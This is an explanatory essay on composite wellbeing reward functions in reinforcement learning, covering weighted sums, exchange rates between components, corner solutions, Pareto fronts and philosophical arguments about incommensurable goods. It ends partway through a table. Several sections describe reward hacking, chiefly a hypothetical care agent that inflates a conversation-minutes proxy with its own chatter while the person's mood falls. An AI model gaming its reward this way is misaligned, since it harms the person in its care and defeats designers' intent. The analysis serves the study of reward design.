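# Composite reward functions built from wellbeing proxies, and how they fail under optimisation

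## What is a composite wellbeing reward, and why do designers build one?

A composite wellbeing reward is a single number that stands for how well someone is doing. A designer measures several things about a person, such as health, mood and contact with others, and combines these measurements, called components, using a formula. The designer then sets an artificial agent to make the result as large as it can. The most common formula is a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a fixed number and adds the results. Researchers have built or proposed rewards of this general form for robots that help people with dementia, for a robot that leads physiotherapy exercises, and for software that supports people in poor mental health.

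### How an agent learns from a reward

Composite rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is a description of its situation, such as the hour, the person's latest heart rate and whether they have had lunch. The agent takes an action, such as suggesting a walk, starting a conversation or keeping quiet. The situation then changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its policy, and the agent learns by changing this policy to get more reward.

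"More reward" has to cover more than the next step, because an action that pays now can spoil what comes after. So the agent maximises the return, the total of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps later counts for about 60 per cent as much, and a steady reward of 1 per step for ever adds up to 20 rather than growing without limit. An agent with γ near 0 chooses the largest immediate reward, while one with γ near 1 will accept a low reward now if it leads to higher rewards later.

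Q-learning, a standard method, shows why all this needs a single number. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the return that will follow if it takes that action there and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects the entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

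Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. To find the "best" action in the formula, Q-learning has to rank the actions from worst to best. Suppose a walk promised a health reading of 0.8 and a mood reading of 0.4, and an afternoon film promised 0.5 and 0.7. Neither pair is larger than the other, so Q-learning cannot proceed until somebody decides how much mood makes up for how much health. The designer makes that decision in advance by building a composite reward.

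The general thesis behind the practice is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out one of these conditions in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which is that the goal must rank every pair of possible outcomes. Sutton and three co-authors wrote in 2021 that a single-number reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods which keep the objectives separate are only solutions for special cases. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputes the second claim.

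### The care example

Imagine an agent that looks after an older person living alone. At the end of each day it receives the reward

R = 0.4h + 0.3m + 0.2s + 0.1y

where h is health, as a wearable device measures it; m is mood, as the person reports it; s is social contact, which the agent works out from minutes of conversation; and y is hygiene, from a sensor in the bathroom. Each reading runs from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1, so R runs from 0 to 1 as well.

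Take a middling day: h = 0.7, m = 0.5, s = 0.4 and y = 0.8. Then

R = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.59

That 0.59 is all the feedback the agent gets about the day. Suppose tomorrow it could either persuade the person to take a walk, which would raise h by 0.1, or arrange for a neighbour to visit, which would raise s by 0.3. The walk would add 0.04 to R and the visit 0.06, so if nothing else differs, a well-trained agent arranges the visit.

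Designers use more than one component mostly because an agent with only one will pursue it at the expense of everything else. *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025) describes an exercise robot meant to get as many repetitions out of a patient as it could. Its designers rewarded the square of the number achieved divided by the patient's baseline. Because an agent with only that reward would push patients towards injury, they added a second term, which is highest when the patient's exertion score is a moderate 3 and falls on either side. They gave the two terms weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

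The second term, for exertion, is there to correct a flaw in the first, and whether it succeeds depends on the numbers. If a patient manages one and a half times the baseline, the robot receives 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8 for repetitions, whereas the exertion term can never add more than 0.2. How strongly the exertion term restrains the robot therefore depends on how steeply it drops when the patient is struggling, which another constant in the formula controls. The designers describe the weights as something to tune based on experiments. Part of the appeal of a composite reward is that if the agent behaves badly, designers can change a weight or add a term and train it again.

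### What the four readings stand for

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of wellbeing into three groups. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants or, in a refined version, what one would want if one knew all the relevant facts. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, gives happiness, health, relationships and knowledge as examples.

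Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these theories is right. Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that gives its users any experiences they like, none of them real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that pleasure cannot be all that matters. Desire theories avoid this objection, because a user who wants to write a novel has not written one and so has not got what they want. These theories also suited economists, who could observe choices but had no way to measure pleasure. But people want some things that do them no good, such as addictive drugs. List theories can explain why the drugs are bad for people, but they also imply that something can be good for people who neither like it nor want it.

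A sum such as R looks most like an objective list, because it credits each of several goods separately, whether or not the person cares about that good. For example, y goes up after a bath even if the person loathes baths. A hedonist would keep m and treat the other goods as means to it. A desire theorist would object that nothing in the formula measures what the person wants.

R is odd even as a list of goods. People value hygiene for the sake of health, comfort and dignity, and it is hardly good in itself, so y rewards a means alongside the ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a list theorist has to include every good, and four sensors are unlikely to cover them all.

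Even if the list were right, the readings would still be proxies, measurable stand-ins for things that nobody can measure directly. The wearable measures pulse and movement, but a person can be seriously ill with a normal pulse. The mood score is an answer to a question, and people give cheerful answers to be polite or to end the conversation. The bathroom sensor detects that the tap ran, which doesn't show that the person washed.

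Evidence on social contact shows how loose the connection can be. If company matters because it keeps loneliness away, s should track loneliness closely. *Quality over Quantity*, a study of daily interactions, treats the two as distinct, because some people feel lonely in constant company and others see hardly anyone and do not feel lonely. Among older people in Sweden, *National trends in loneliness and social isolation in older adults* reports correlations between isolation and loneliness of 0.26 to 0.37 in five surveys from 2002 to 2021. Squared, these correlations mean that the two share roughly 7 to 14 per cent of their variation. A Croatian study, *Dimensions of Loneliness Among Older Adults in Osijek-Baranja County*, linked loneliness to how people rated the quality of their contact with family, but found no consistent link with how often they had contact.

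None of these studies measured minutes of conversation as a sensor would, and the Croatian one collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show causation. Still, a designer who chose s because minutes are easy to count has chosen a weak proxy.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A weak proxy can be serviceable as long as nobody acts on it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes the wording as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Later writers have split the law into four variants, but the simple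 version is enough to start with.

In the care example, minutes of conversation looked like a reasonable measure because they ordinarily go along with good company, at least somewhat. People mostly talk to those whose company they like. But an agent rewarded for minutes can produce them itself, by chatting through breakfast and the evening news, and those minutes have no connection with whether the person likes anyone's company. As more of the day's talk comes from the agent, the count becomes a worse measure of how good the person's company is.

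Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its reward in a way that lowers the true value, meaning what the designer or the person really wants. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective, which no one observes, and r̃ for the proxy reward that the agent receives instead. The two tend to rise together early in training. Under strong optimisation, the agent moves towards unusual behaviour that the proxy's makers had few examples of, and r̃ can then keep rising while r* falls.

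Suppose the agent's chatter raises s from 0.4 to 0.9, which increases R from 0.59 to 0.69. The person grows tired of the chatter and reports a worse mood, so m falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and R drops by 0.03 to 0.66. Because R is still above its original 0.59, further training will strengthen the habit. The mood component reflected the problem, but its weight was too small to offset the gain from s.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to compressing many human aims into a single reward, so that very different behaviours end up with the same score. Compare the middling day above with another on which h = 0.9, m = 0.2, s = 0.5 and y = 0.7. The person is healthier but miserable, and R is again 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.59. An agent that learns from R alone has no reason to prefer either day.

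### Rewards of this kind in care research

The care example is invented, but researchers have used rewards of the same form. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to help a simulated person with dementia through a shopping exercise. The person has to find three items on a list and then pick out the right cash. The exercise is divided into small subtasks, such as identifying an item and then picking it up.

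At any moment the person may be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. Each of these is either present or absent, which makes sixteen possible states. The robot can do nothing, encourage the person ("Keep at it"), give a cue that is usually phrased as a question ("Is there anything missing?"), or give a direct instruction ("Check the recipe again"). After five failed tries at a subtask, the robot moves the person on to the next one.

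The patient is simulated as a set of probabilities, which Yuan and colleagues chose from their assumptions and earlier observations of people with dementia. At each step, forgetfulness and confusion each have a base chance of 30 per cent of setting in, disengagement 20 per cent and anger 5 per cent, and without help they almost never lift. Encouragement clears anger or disengagement 95 per cent of the time but has no effect on memory. An instruction clears forgetfulness and confusion, also 95 per cent of the time, but has no effect on anger. A cue works less often, leaving forgetfulness in place 40 per cent of the time and confusion 60 per cent. A language model, GPT-4o, turns these states into speech and gestures.

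The designers wanted the robot to keep the person in good spirits and to get the task done with as little help as possible, so that the person stayed engaged and independent. They turned those aims into a sum with the following weights.

| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| The person is forgetful | −1 |
| The person is confused | −1 |
| The person is angry | −5 |
| The person is disengaged | −1 |
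| Another try at the subtask | −1 |
| Another timestep | −1 |
| Subtask completed | +50 |
| … with no help | 0 |
| … with encouragement | −1 |
| … with a cue | −3 |
| … with a direct instruction | −5 |
| Subtask skipped | −10 |
| Whole task completed | +20 |

The penalty for anger is five times that for each of the other three conditions because the designers wanted the robot to deal with anger first. The penalty for help applies only when the person completes a subtask, so success after a cue earns 50 − 3 = 47 points before the penalties for the try and the timestep. Those two penalties overlap, since every try takes a timestep. A failed try by someone angry and confused loses 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points.

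The robot learned by Q-learning, with γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.05, over 6,000 rounds of 30 shopping trips each. In one version, it took a random action a tenth of the time throughout. In another, its actions were almost entirely random at first and became less so over time. Both versions ended with an average return of about 140, compared with about 70 for a robot that chose at random how to help.

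The robot's learned behaviour is mostly sensible. It encourages a person who is angry, and it gives direct instructions to one who is both forgetful and confused. More surprisingly, the policy with the highest return, 144.3, gives a cue to a person with no difficulty, even though the designers had asked for minimal help and set no penalty for silence. A version that gave an instruction instead scored 139.2, and one that gave encouragement scored 133.5.

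The probabilities in the simulation probably explain this. Giving a cue to an untroubled person cuts the chance of new forgetfulness or confusion from at least 30 per cent to zero, and it deducts only three points, when a completed subtask earns fifty. A real person who was managing well might find constant prompting annoying, but cues have no effect on anger in the simulation.

The figure of 140 shows that Q-learning is good at maximising this sum against this model of a patient. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that higher returns do not necessarily mean better care. They were the only people who had reviewed the dialogues, and in one the robot mistook a reasonable question about what to do next for a sign of forgetfulness. They plan to involve dementia-care experts and people with Alzheimer's disease.

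Other groups have used or proposed similar formulas. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot for reminiscence therapy, in which people with dementia talk about their memories. The reward was a sum of points for relevant answers, pleasant emotion and freedom from confusion, and the patient was again simulated. In *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, Keerthana and Gupta (2025) propose a weighted sum of engagement and emotional fit minus a penalty for safety violations, but report no experiment.

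The most recent example, from June 2026, modifies the plain sum. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to talk with a simulated dementia patient. They stress that the agent cannot observe the patient's true welfare. At each turn, the agent earns reward for any drop in the patient's distress or resistance to care, each scored from 0 to 3. Because the reward depends on the change instead of the level, the agent is not penalised if the patient was already crying when the conversation began. At the end, a second language model scores progress on the care task, the manner of the care and the patient's final state. The method converts each score into a rank among several attempts at the same scenario and adds up the ranks.

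Safety is checked separately rather than added to the other scores. If the check finds a violation, such as coercing a patient who is becoming more upset, a fixed penalty replaces all other reward for that attempt. Song and colleagues give this reason: "Safety failures cannot be traded against task progress."

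## What does a fixed set of weights commit the agent to?

Song and colleagues kept safety separate from their other scores because an agent that maximises a sum can make up for a loss on one component with a gain on another. The weights determine how large that gain must be.

### Exchange rates

In the care example, a fall of 0.1 in health lowers R by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and a rise of 0.4 in hygiene raises it by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Together they leave R unchanged, so the agent has no reason to avoid a plan that leaves the person cleaner but less healthy. A rise of 0.2 in social contact or about 0.13 in mood would also offset the same loss of health.

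For any two components i and j, a loss and a gain cancel when

wᵢ × (loss in i) = wⱼ × (gain in j)

so it takes wᵢ/wⱼ units of j to replace one unit of i. This ratio is the exchange rate, and between health and hygiene it is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the same ratio for the indices with which international organisations rank countries, and they point out that it is a constant. The current levels of the components do not appear in it. Health could fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which might be a cold, or from 0.2 to 0.1, which might be an emergency, and 0.4 of hygiene makes up for either.

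The exchange rate between components is constant only in a weighted sum. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) treats the weighted sum as one member of a larger family of indices. In most of the family, the exchange rate depends on the weights, on how steeply each reading rises with the quantity it measures, and on how much of each good the person already has. In a weighted sum, how much the person already has doesn't affect the rate, and the components become what economists call perfect substitutes.

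Each reading is capped at 1, which limits how much lost health a single minor component can offset. Hygiene can add at most 0.1 to R, enough to offset a loss of 0.25 in health. Together, though, the minor components can offset a health reading of zero. A day with h = 0 and the other three readings at 1 gives R = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.60. The middling day, with health at 0.7, gave 0.59, so the agent would prefer the day with zero health.

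Few designers intend anything like this when they choose weights. They usually give the largest weight to whatever they think matters most, and Munda and Nardo quote a 2003 OECD document that recommends doing so. Munda and Nardo object that importance belongs to the good itself, whereas a weight in a sum can only express a rate of exchange between two measurements. Someone who gives health a weight of 0.4 and hygiene 0.1 may only want to say that health matters more, but the weights also let a four-point gain in hygiene make up for a one-point loss in health.

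### Weights and scales

The rate also depends on how the designer converted each raw measurement into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose s reaches 1 at 240 minutes of conversation. An hour's talk then adds 0.25 to s and 0.05 to R, which offsets a fall of 0.125 in health. If the designer sets the top of the scale at 120 minutes instead, the same hour adds 0.5 to s and 0.10 to R, which offsets a fall of 0.25. The weight on s is still 0.2, but each minute of conversation now adds twice as much to R, and the designer would have to cut the weight to 0.1 to undo the change.

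A reading's effect on R also depends on how much it varies in practice. If the wearable's score for this person stays between 0.65 and 0.75, health can shift R by at most 0.04. If mood swings between 0.2 and 0.9, it can shift R by 0.21. Mood then accounts for most of the difference in R between good and bad days, although health has the larger weight.

Even when every reading is put on a common scale, the weights needed to express a given trade-off depend on how each quantity is measured. Munda and Nardo show this with three imaginary countries and a judgement that one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income. Dividing each country's income by the highest, 100,000 million euros, turns that sum into 0.001. If the index uses income per head instead, they restate the trade-off as 100 euros a head, and dividing by the highest figure, 32,000 euros, gives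 about 0.003. The weight on income then has to fall to about a third of its former value to express the same trade-off.

Engineers who train language models on several rewards have the same problem. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training a model on two rewards. One lies between 0 and 1, and the other is based on the model's confidence in its own output and varies in size with the model's vocabulary. When the researchers combined the two before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the updates to the model by roughly a factor of ten, and the other had almost no effect. They corrected this using the method in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalises each reward separately by subtracting its average over a group of answers to the same question and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The method then weights the rewards and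 adds them.

Dividing each component by its standard deviation stops one from dominating another, but it also changes the exchange rate between them. Suppose health has a weight of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while mood has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Before the division, one unit of health is worth 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3 units of mood. Afterwards it is worth (0.4/0.02)/(0.3/0.2), or about 13. The designer did not choose this rate and cannot see it from the weights alone. It also drifts during training, because the agent's behaviour changes how much each reading varies.

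The choice of weights can greatly change the final ranking. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study of quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas, in which 134 areas could rank first, depending on the weights.

### Why sums push towards extremes

Suppose the agent has six hours a day to spend on the person, and each hour spent on a component raises that component's reading by a fixed amount.

| Component | Gain per hour | Weight | Gain in R per hour |
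|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Mood | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Social contact | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Hygiene | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

An hour spent on contact brings more reward than an hour spent on anything else, and this stays true until the contact reading, s, is full. On the middling day s starts at 0.4, which leaves room for the agent to spend all six hours on contact, and R rises from 0.59 to 0.71. A more even day, with two hours each for contact and mood and one each for health and hygiene, would raise R to only about 0.68. Health gets no time, even though it has twice the weight of contact, because the agent chooses by weight multiplied by how much an hour raises the reading.

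If the designer moves weight from contact to mood in steps of 0.01, the agent switches all six hours from contact to mood at once, with no gradual shift towards balance. At weights of 0.33 for mood and 0.17 for contact, the hourly gains are 0.0165 and 0.0170, so all six hours go to contact. At 0.34 and 0.16, the gains are 0.0170 and 0.0160, so all six go to mood. Mathematicians call such results corner solutions, because a sum under a straight-line limit like this one is highest at a corner of the available options.

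The corners depend on each hour being as productive as the last. If the gain from contact fell by 0.02 with each hour, the first three hours would add 0.020, 0.016 and 0.012 to R, and the agent would switch to mood after the second hour. The benefit of real company probably does diminish in this way, but a count of conversation minutes rises as much in the fifth hour as in the first. A proxy that rises in proportion to time can therefore lead the agent to a corner even when optimising the underlying good would not.

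In experiments on language models, changing the weights similarly had little effect until one weight was low enough. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight on length was lowered to 0.25. They attribute this to short answers being much easier to produce than correct ones, so the model earns the length reward first.

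Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, offer a rule for predicting which components will suffer. To a first approximation, a small training step raises a component if that component tends to be high when the total is high, and lowers it if the two tend to move in opposite directions. Statisticians measure this tendency by covariance, which for a weighted sum breaks up neatly:

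Cov(m, R) = 0.4 Cov(m, h) + 0.3 Var(m) + 0.2 Cov(m, s) + 0.1 Cov(m, y)

Suppose the chattering agent chatters on half of its days. On those days contact (s) is 0.9 and mood (m) is 0.4. On the others s is 0.4 and m is 0.5, while health and hygiene never change. Then Var(m) is 0.0025 and Cov(m, s) is −0.0125. With weights of 0.3 on mood and 0.2 on contact, the covariance of mood with the reward is 0.3 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × (−0.0125) = −0.00175. Because this is negative, the next step of training will make the person's mood worse, even though mood has a positive weight, and a larger one than contact.

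Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Under the plain weighted sum, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems ended at 0.358, 0.149 below its peak. On one small model nearly every method sacrificed accuracy, while on a newer model of similar size only the plain sum did, and most of the others improved all three. A sum need not damage its harder components, but in these tests it protected them least reliably.

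### Balanced outcomes that no weights select

Sometimes there are no better weights for the designer to find. Suppose the agent can arrange the person's life in one of three ways, each described by a pair of readings for health and contact. A strict exercise programme gives (1, 0), constant visits give (0, 1), and a mixture of the two gives (0.45, 0.45) because some time is lost in switching. All three are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no component can rise without another falling.

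If health has weight w and contact has weight 1 − w, the two extremes score w and 1 − w, and the mixture scores 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extremes always wins. If the mixture had yielded (0.55, 0.55), it would have won for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. On a graph of health against contact, a weighted sum can select the mixture only if the mixture lies on or above the straight line joining the two extremes.

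Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, brought this problem to the attention of people who train agents and supplied three test problems with known Pareto fronts. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and his co-authors also rely on it, writing that no linear weighting will favour an outcome in a concave part of the front. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared several algorithms on simple simulated tasks and report that methods that combine the objectives into one number often struggle to trace the front accurately.

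The standard reply is to let the agent choose between exercise and visits by tossing a coin, which achieves (0.5, 0.5) on average and beats the mixture in both components. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, prove more generally that if the agent may choose at random, then for any policy, some lottery over policies that are each optimal under some set of weights does at least as well on average in every component. On this view, the dent in the front matters only if policies must be deterministic.

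But an agent maximising the weighted sum has no reason to choose the lottery, because the lottery's value is a weighted average of w and 1 − w, which can never exceed the larger of the two. The agent is indifferent when w is exactly 0.5 and otherwise prefers one of the extremes. A designer who wants the lottery has to add the randomness separately.

No individual gets the average outcome of (0.5, 0.5), because each person gets either exercise without company or company without exercise. Roijers and colleagues concede that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate.

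This disagreement comes from a choice about whether to average outcomes before or after judging them. Suppose the value of an outcome is health multiplied by contact, so that an outcome that lacks either one is worth nothing. The utility of expected returns averages the outcomes first and then judges the average, which makes the coin toss worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the mixture worth 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. The expected utility of returns judges each outcome as someone would live it and then averages the judgements. The coin toss is then worth nothing, since both of its outcomes contain a zero, and the mixture is still worth 0.2025.

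*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average costs with a patient who will undergo a treatment once. For the company, the designer can average the outcomes and then score the average, but for the patient, each possible outcome has to be scored before averaging. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A designer who uses one therefore can't express the patient's point of view where it differs from the company's.

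The older person in the care example is an in-between case, since the agent looks after the same person every day. It could alternate exercise and visits from day to day, which would be fine for some goods. But R also doesn't depend on how good and bad days are spread out. Apart from discounting, a mood of 0.5 every day is worth the same as a mood of 1 on even days and 0 on odd ones. Mertens and colleagues argue that harms can build up over several periods at once. In their example of toxic exposure at work, a single large dose, a month's total and a long-run average can each do damage. They show that guarding against different kinds of exposure leads to different work schedules, and say that existing methods don't handle all of them together.

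### How much can wrong weights cost?

Suppose, more favourably, that the true value really is a weighted sum of the same four components, and the designer has merely got the weights wrong. Call the true weights vᵢ and the designer's weights wᵢ, so that V = Σvᵢxᵢ and R = Σwᵢxᵢ. Let a be the available outcome with the highest V, and b the one that the agent chooses because it has the highest R. The loss is V(a) − V(b), and

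V(a) − V(b) = [V(a) − R(a)] + [R(a) − R(b)] + [R(b) − V(b)]

≤ [V(a) − R(a)] + [R(b) − V(b)] = Σ(vᵢ − wᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ)

≤ Σ|vᵢ − wᵢ|

The second line drops R(a) − R(b), which cannot be positive because the agent chose b. The third holds because two readings between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1.

Suppose the person's weights are 0.4 for health, 0.4 for mood, 0.1 for contact and 0.1 for hygiene. They differ from the designer's by 0.1 on mood and 0.1 on contact, so the loss is at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The person would want all six available hours spent on mood, which would raise V by 6 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.12. The agent spends them on contact, which raises V by 6 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.06. The loss is therefore 0.06, well below the bound. In other cases, the loss can equal the bound. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the designer's are 0.5 each, and the choice is between (1, 0) and (0, 1),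 the agent is indifferent and may pick (0, 1), which is worse by 0.2.

These figures are for a single day. For a return with γ = 0.95, the bound is twenty times as large, as is the return itself.

This result is reassuring because it means that slightly wrong weights do limited harm, even when they send the agent to the wrong corner. But it rests on several assumptions. The agent must find the outcome with the highest R, and any shortfall is added to the bound. The readings must stay between 0 and 1, since a component with ten times the range can do ten times the damage. If the designer leaves out a good that belongs in the true sum, its designer's weight is zero, so its whole true weight is added to the bound. And if the true value is not a sum, for example if it is the product of health and company, there are no true weights to compare with and the proof does not apply.

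The most important assumption is that the readings are accurate. If the chattering agent's designer had chosen exactly the right weights, the bound would be zero, but R would still rise by 0.07. The true value would fall by 0.03 along with the person's mood, because the agent's talk is worthless as company.

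## Can health, mood and company be put on one scale at all?

The limit on the loss from wrong weights applies only if correct weights exist. Some philosophers doubt that goods as different as health and company share any common measure. If they are right, there are no correct weights for a designer to find.

### No common unit, or no ranking

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable things, which no common scale of units can measure precisely, from incomparable things, between which no relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds. Incommensurable things may still be comparable, since one option can be morally better than another without being better by an exact number of units. A week in hospital with pneumonia is plainly worse than a healthy week with unwashed hair, whether or not health and hygiene have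 a common unit.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s shaped the present debate, used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), quote his definition, on which two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not of equal value. Saying that two options cannot be ranked in this way is a much stronger claim than saying that they lack a common unit.

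Chang adds that things can only be compared in some respect. Apples and oranges, for example, can be compared by how well they prevent scurvy. Two care plans might be compared by how well the person's life goes under each. If one plan brings health and the other brings company, that difference alone doesn't show that they can't be compared in this way.

A ranking without units would be enough for an agent that only chose between guaranteed outcomes. An agent trained by reinforcement learning also has to average rewards over possible outcomes and add them up over days. Suppose a quiet day at home ranks above a day in hospital and below a day at the seaside. Whether the quiet day is better than an even chance of the other two depends on how much better each day is than the next, which a ranking leaves out. So even the weaker doubt, about units, is a problem for a reward function.

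Raz also gave a reason for thinking that company in particular is hard to price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the case of someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant, and Raz held that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what it takes to have a companion. He did not mean that companionship is worth more than money, because that would imply that people who choose the money act against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

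### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the care agent can offer two plans for the coming month. In the walking plan, a physiotherapist takes the person out every morning, which leaves little time for visitors. In the company plan, the person goes to a lunch club every day and gets less exercise. The person has tried both and thinks neither is better. Adding a café stop to the walk would slightly improve the walking plan.

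1. The walking plan is neither better nor worse than the company plan.
2. The walking plan with a café stop is better than the walking plan without one.
3. The walking plan with a café stop is still not better than the company plan.
4. If the two original plans were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By steps 2 and 3, the walking plan with a café stop is better than one and not the other, so the original plans are not equally good.
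5. Therefore the walking plan is not better than the company plan, not worse, and not equally good.

Raz made the same point with a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Chang named the argument, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

If the argument succeeds, no function that gives each plan a single real number can match the person's judgements. Suppose such a function V existed, with higher numbers for better plans. By step 1, V(walking) is neither higher nor lower than V(company), so the two are equal. The café stop improves the walking plan, so V(walking with café) is higher than V(company). That would make walking with the café stop better than company, which contradicts step 3. The proof does not depend on weights or addition, so replacing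 the sum with another aggregation rule would not help.

Suppose the walking plan gives h = 0.8 and s = 0.2, the company plan gives h = 0.6 and s = 0.6, and both give m = 0.5 and y = 0.8. R is then 0.59 for each. If the café stop raises the walking plan's m to 0.52, its R rises to 0.596. The agent then always chooses the walk, although the person doesn't think a cup of coffee decides between the two plans.

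### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Perhaps one of the plans is better and the person can't tell which. A designer who believes this can keep a single function and have the agent maximise its expected value, as it would under any other uncertainty.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang answers with cases in which people have authority over the facts. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judge that neither tastes better to you right now. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't prefer it to the sorbet. It is hard to see what you could be missing about your own present taste. Chang says the same about judging whether a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headache hurts less.

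This answer works well for mood, because people are the best judges of their own mood. It works less well for the care plans as a whole, because the plans also differ in their effects on the person's heart over ten years, and the person may be wrong about those effects. Ignorance may explain only part of the difficulty.

John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly not, but for those in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, however carefully anyone counts their hairs. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. If so, step 1 is not strictly true, because it is indeterminate whether the walking plan is better, worse or equal, and the argument has not ruled out that one of the three holds. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability in Raz's sense cannot coexist, but that argument rests on a principle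 to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples.

In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang raises two objections to the vagueness view. The first is that an arbitrary ruling settles a vague case completely but leaves something unresolved in a hard choice. If a club for bald men rules that a borderline applicant counts as bald, there is nothing more to ask, but if a designer rules that the walking plan is better, the person can still reasonably wonder whether it is. The second is that hard choices rationally permit a series of decisions that ends in something worse than the chooser could have had, whereas vague cases do not.

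Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which is to be on a par. *Hard Choices* explains this by treating the difference in value between two options as having a size and a direction. When one option is better, the difference has some size and favours that option. When they are equally good, its size is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither. The sorbet and the pie are both delicious but in very different ways, so the difference in their value is not zero, yet it favours neither dessert.

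Chang argues that things on a par are comparable by imagining a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. Chang thinks a small step along the row could not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains someone removes. The objection is serious, but it weakens only the case for calling the plans comparable and does not affect the small-improvement argument.

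### What a scalar reward requires

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three co-authors, sets five conditions that preferences must meet for a scalar reward (a single number) to express them. The preferences are over histories, which are sequences of events the agent might bring about, and over lotteries between histories.

| Condition | What it demands | A goal that breaks it |
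|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other | Choosing between plans that are on a par |
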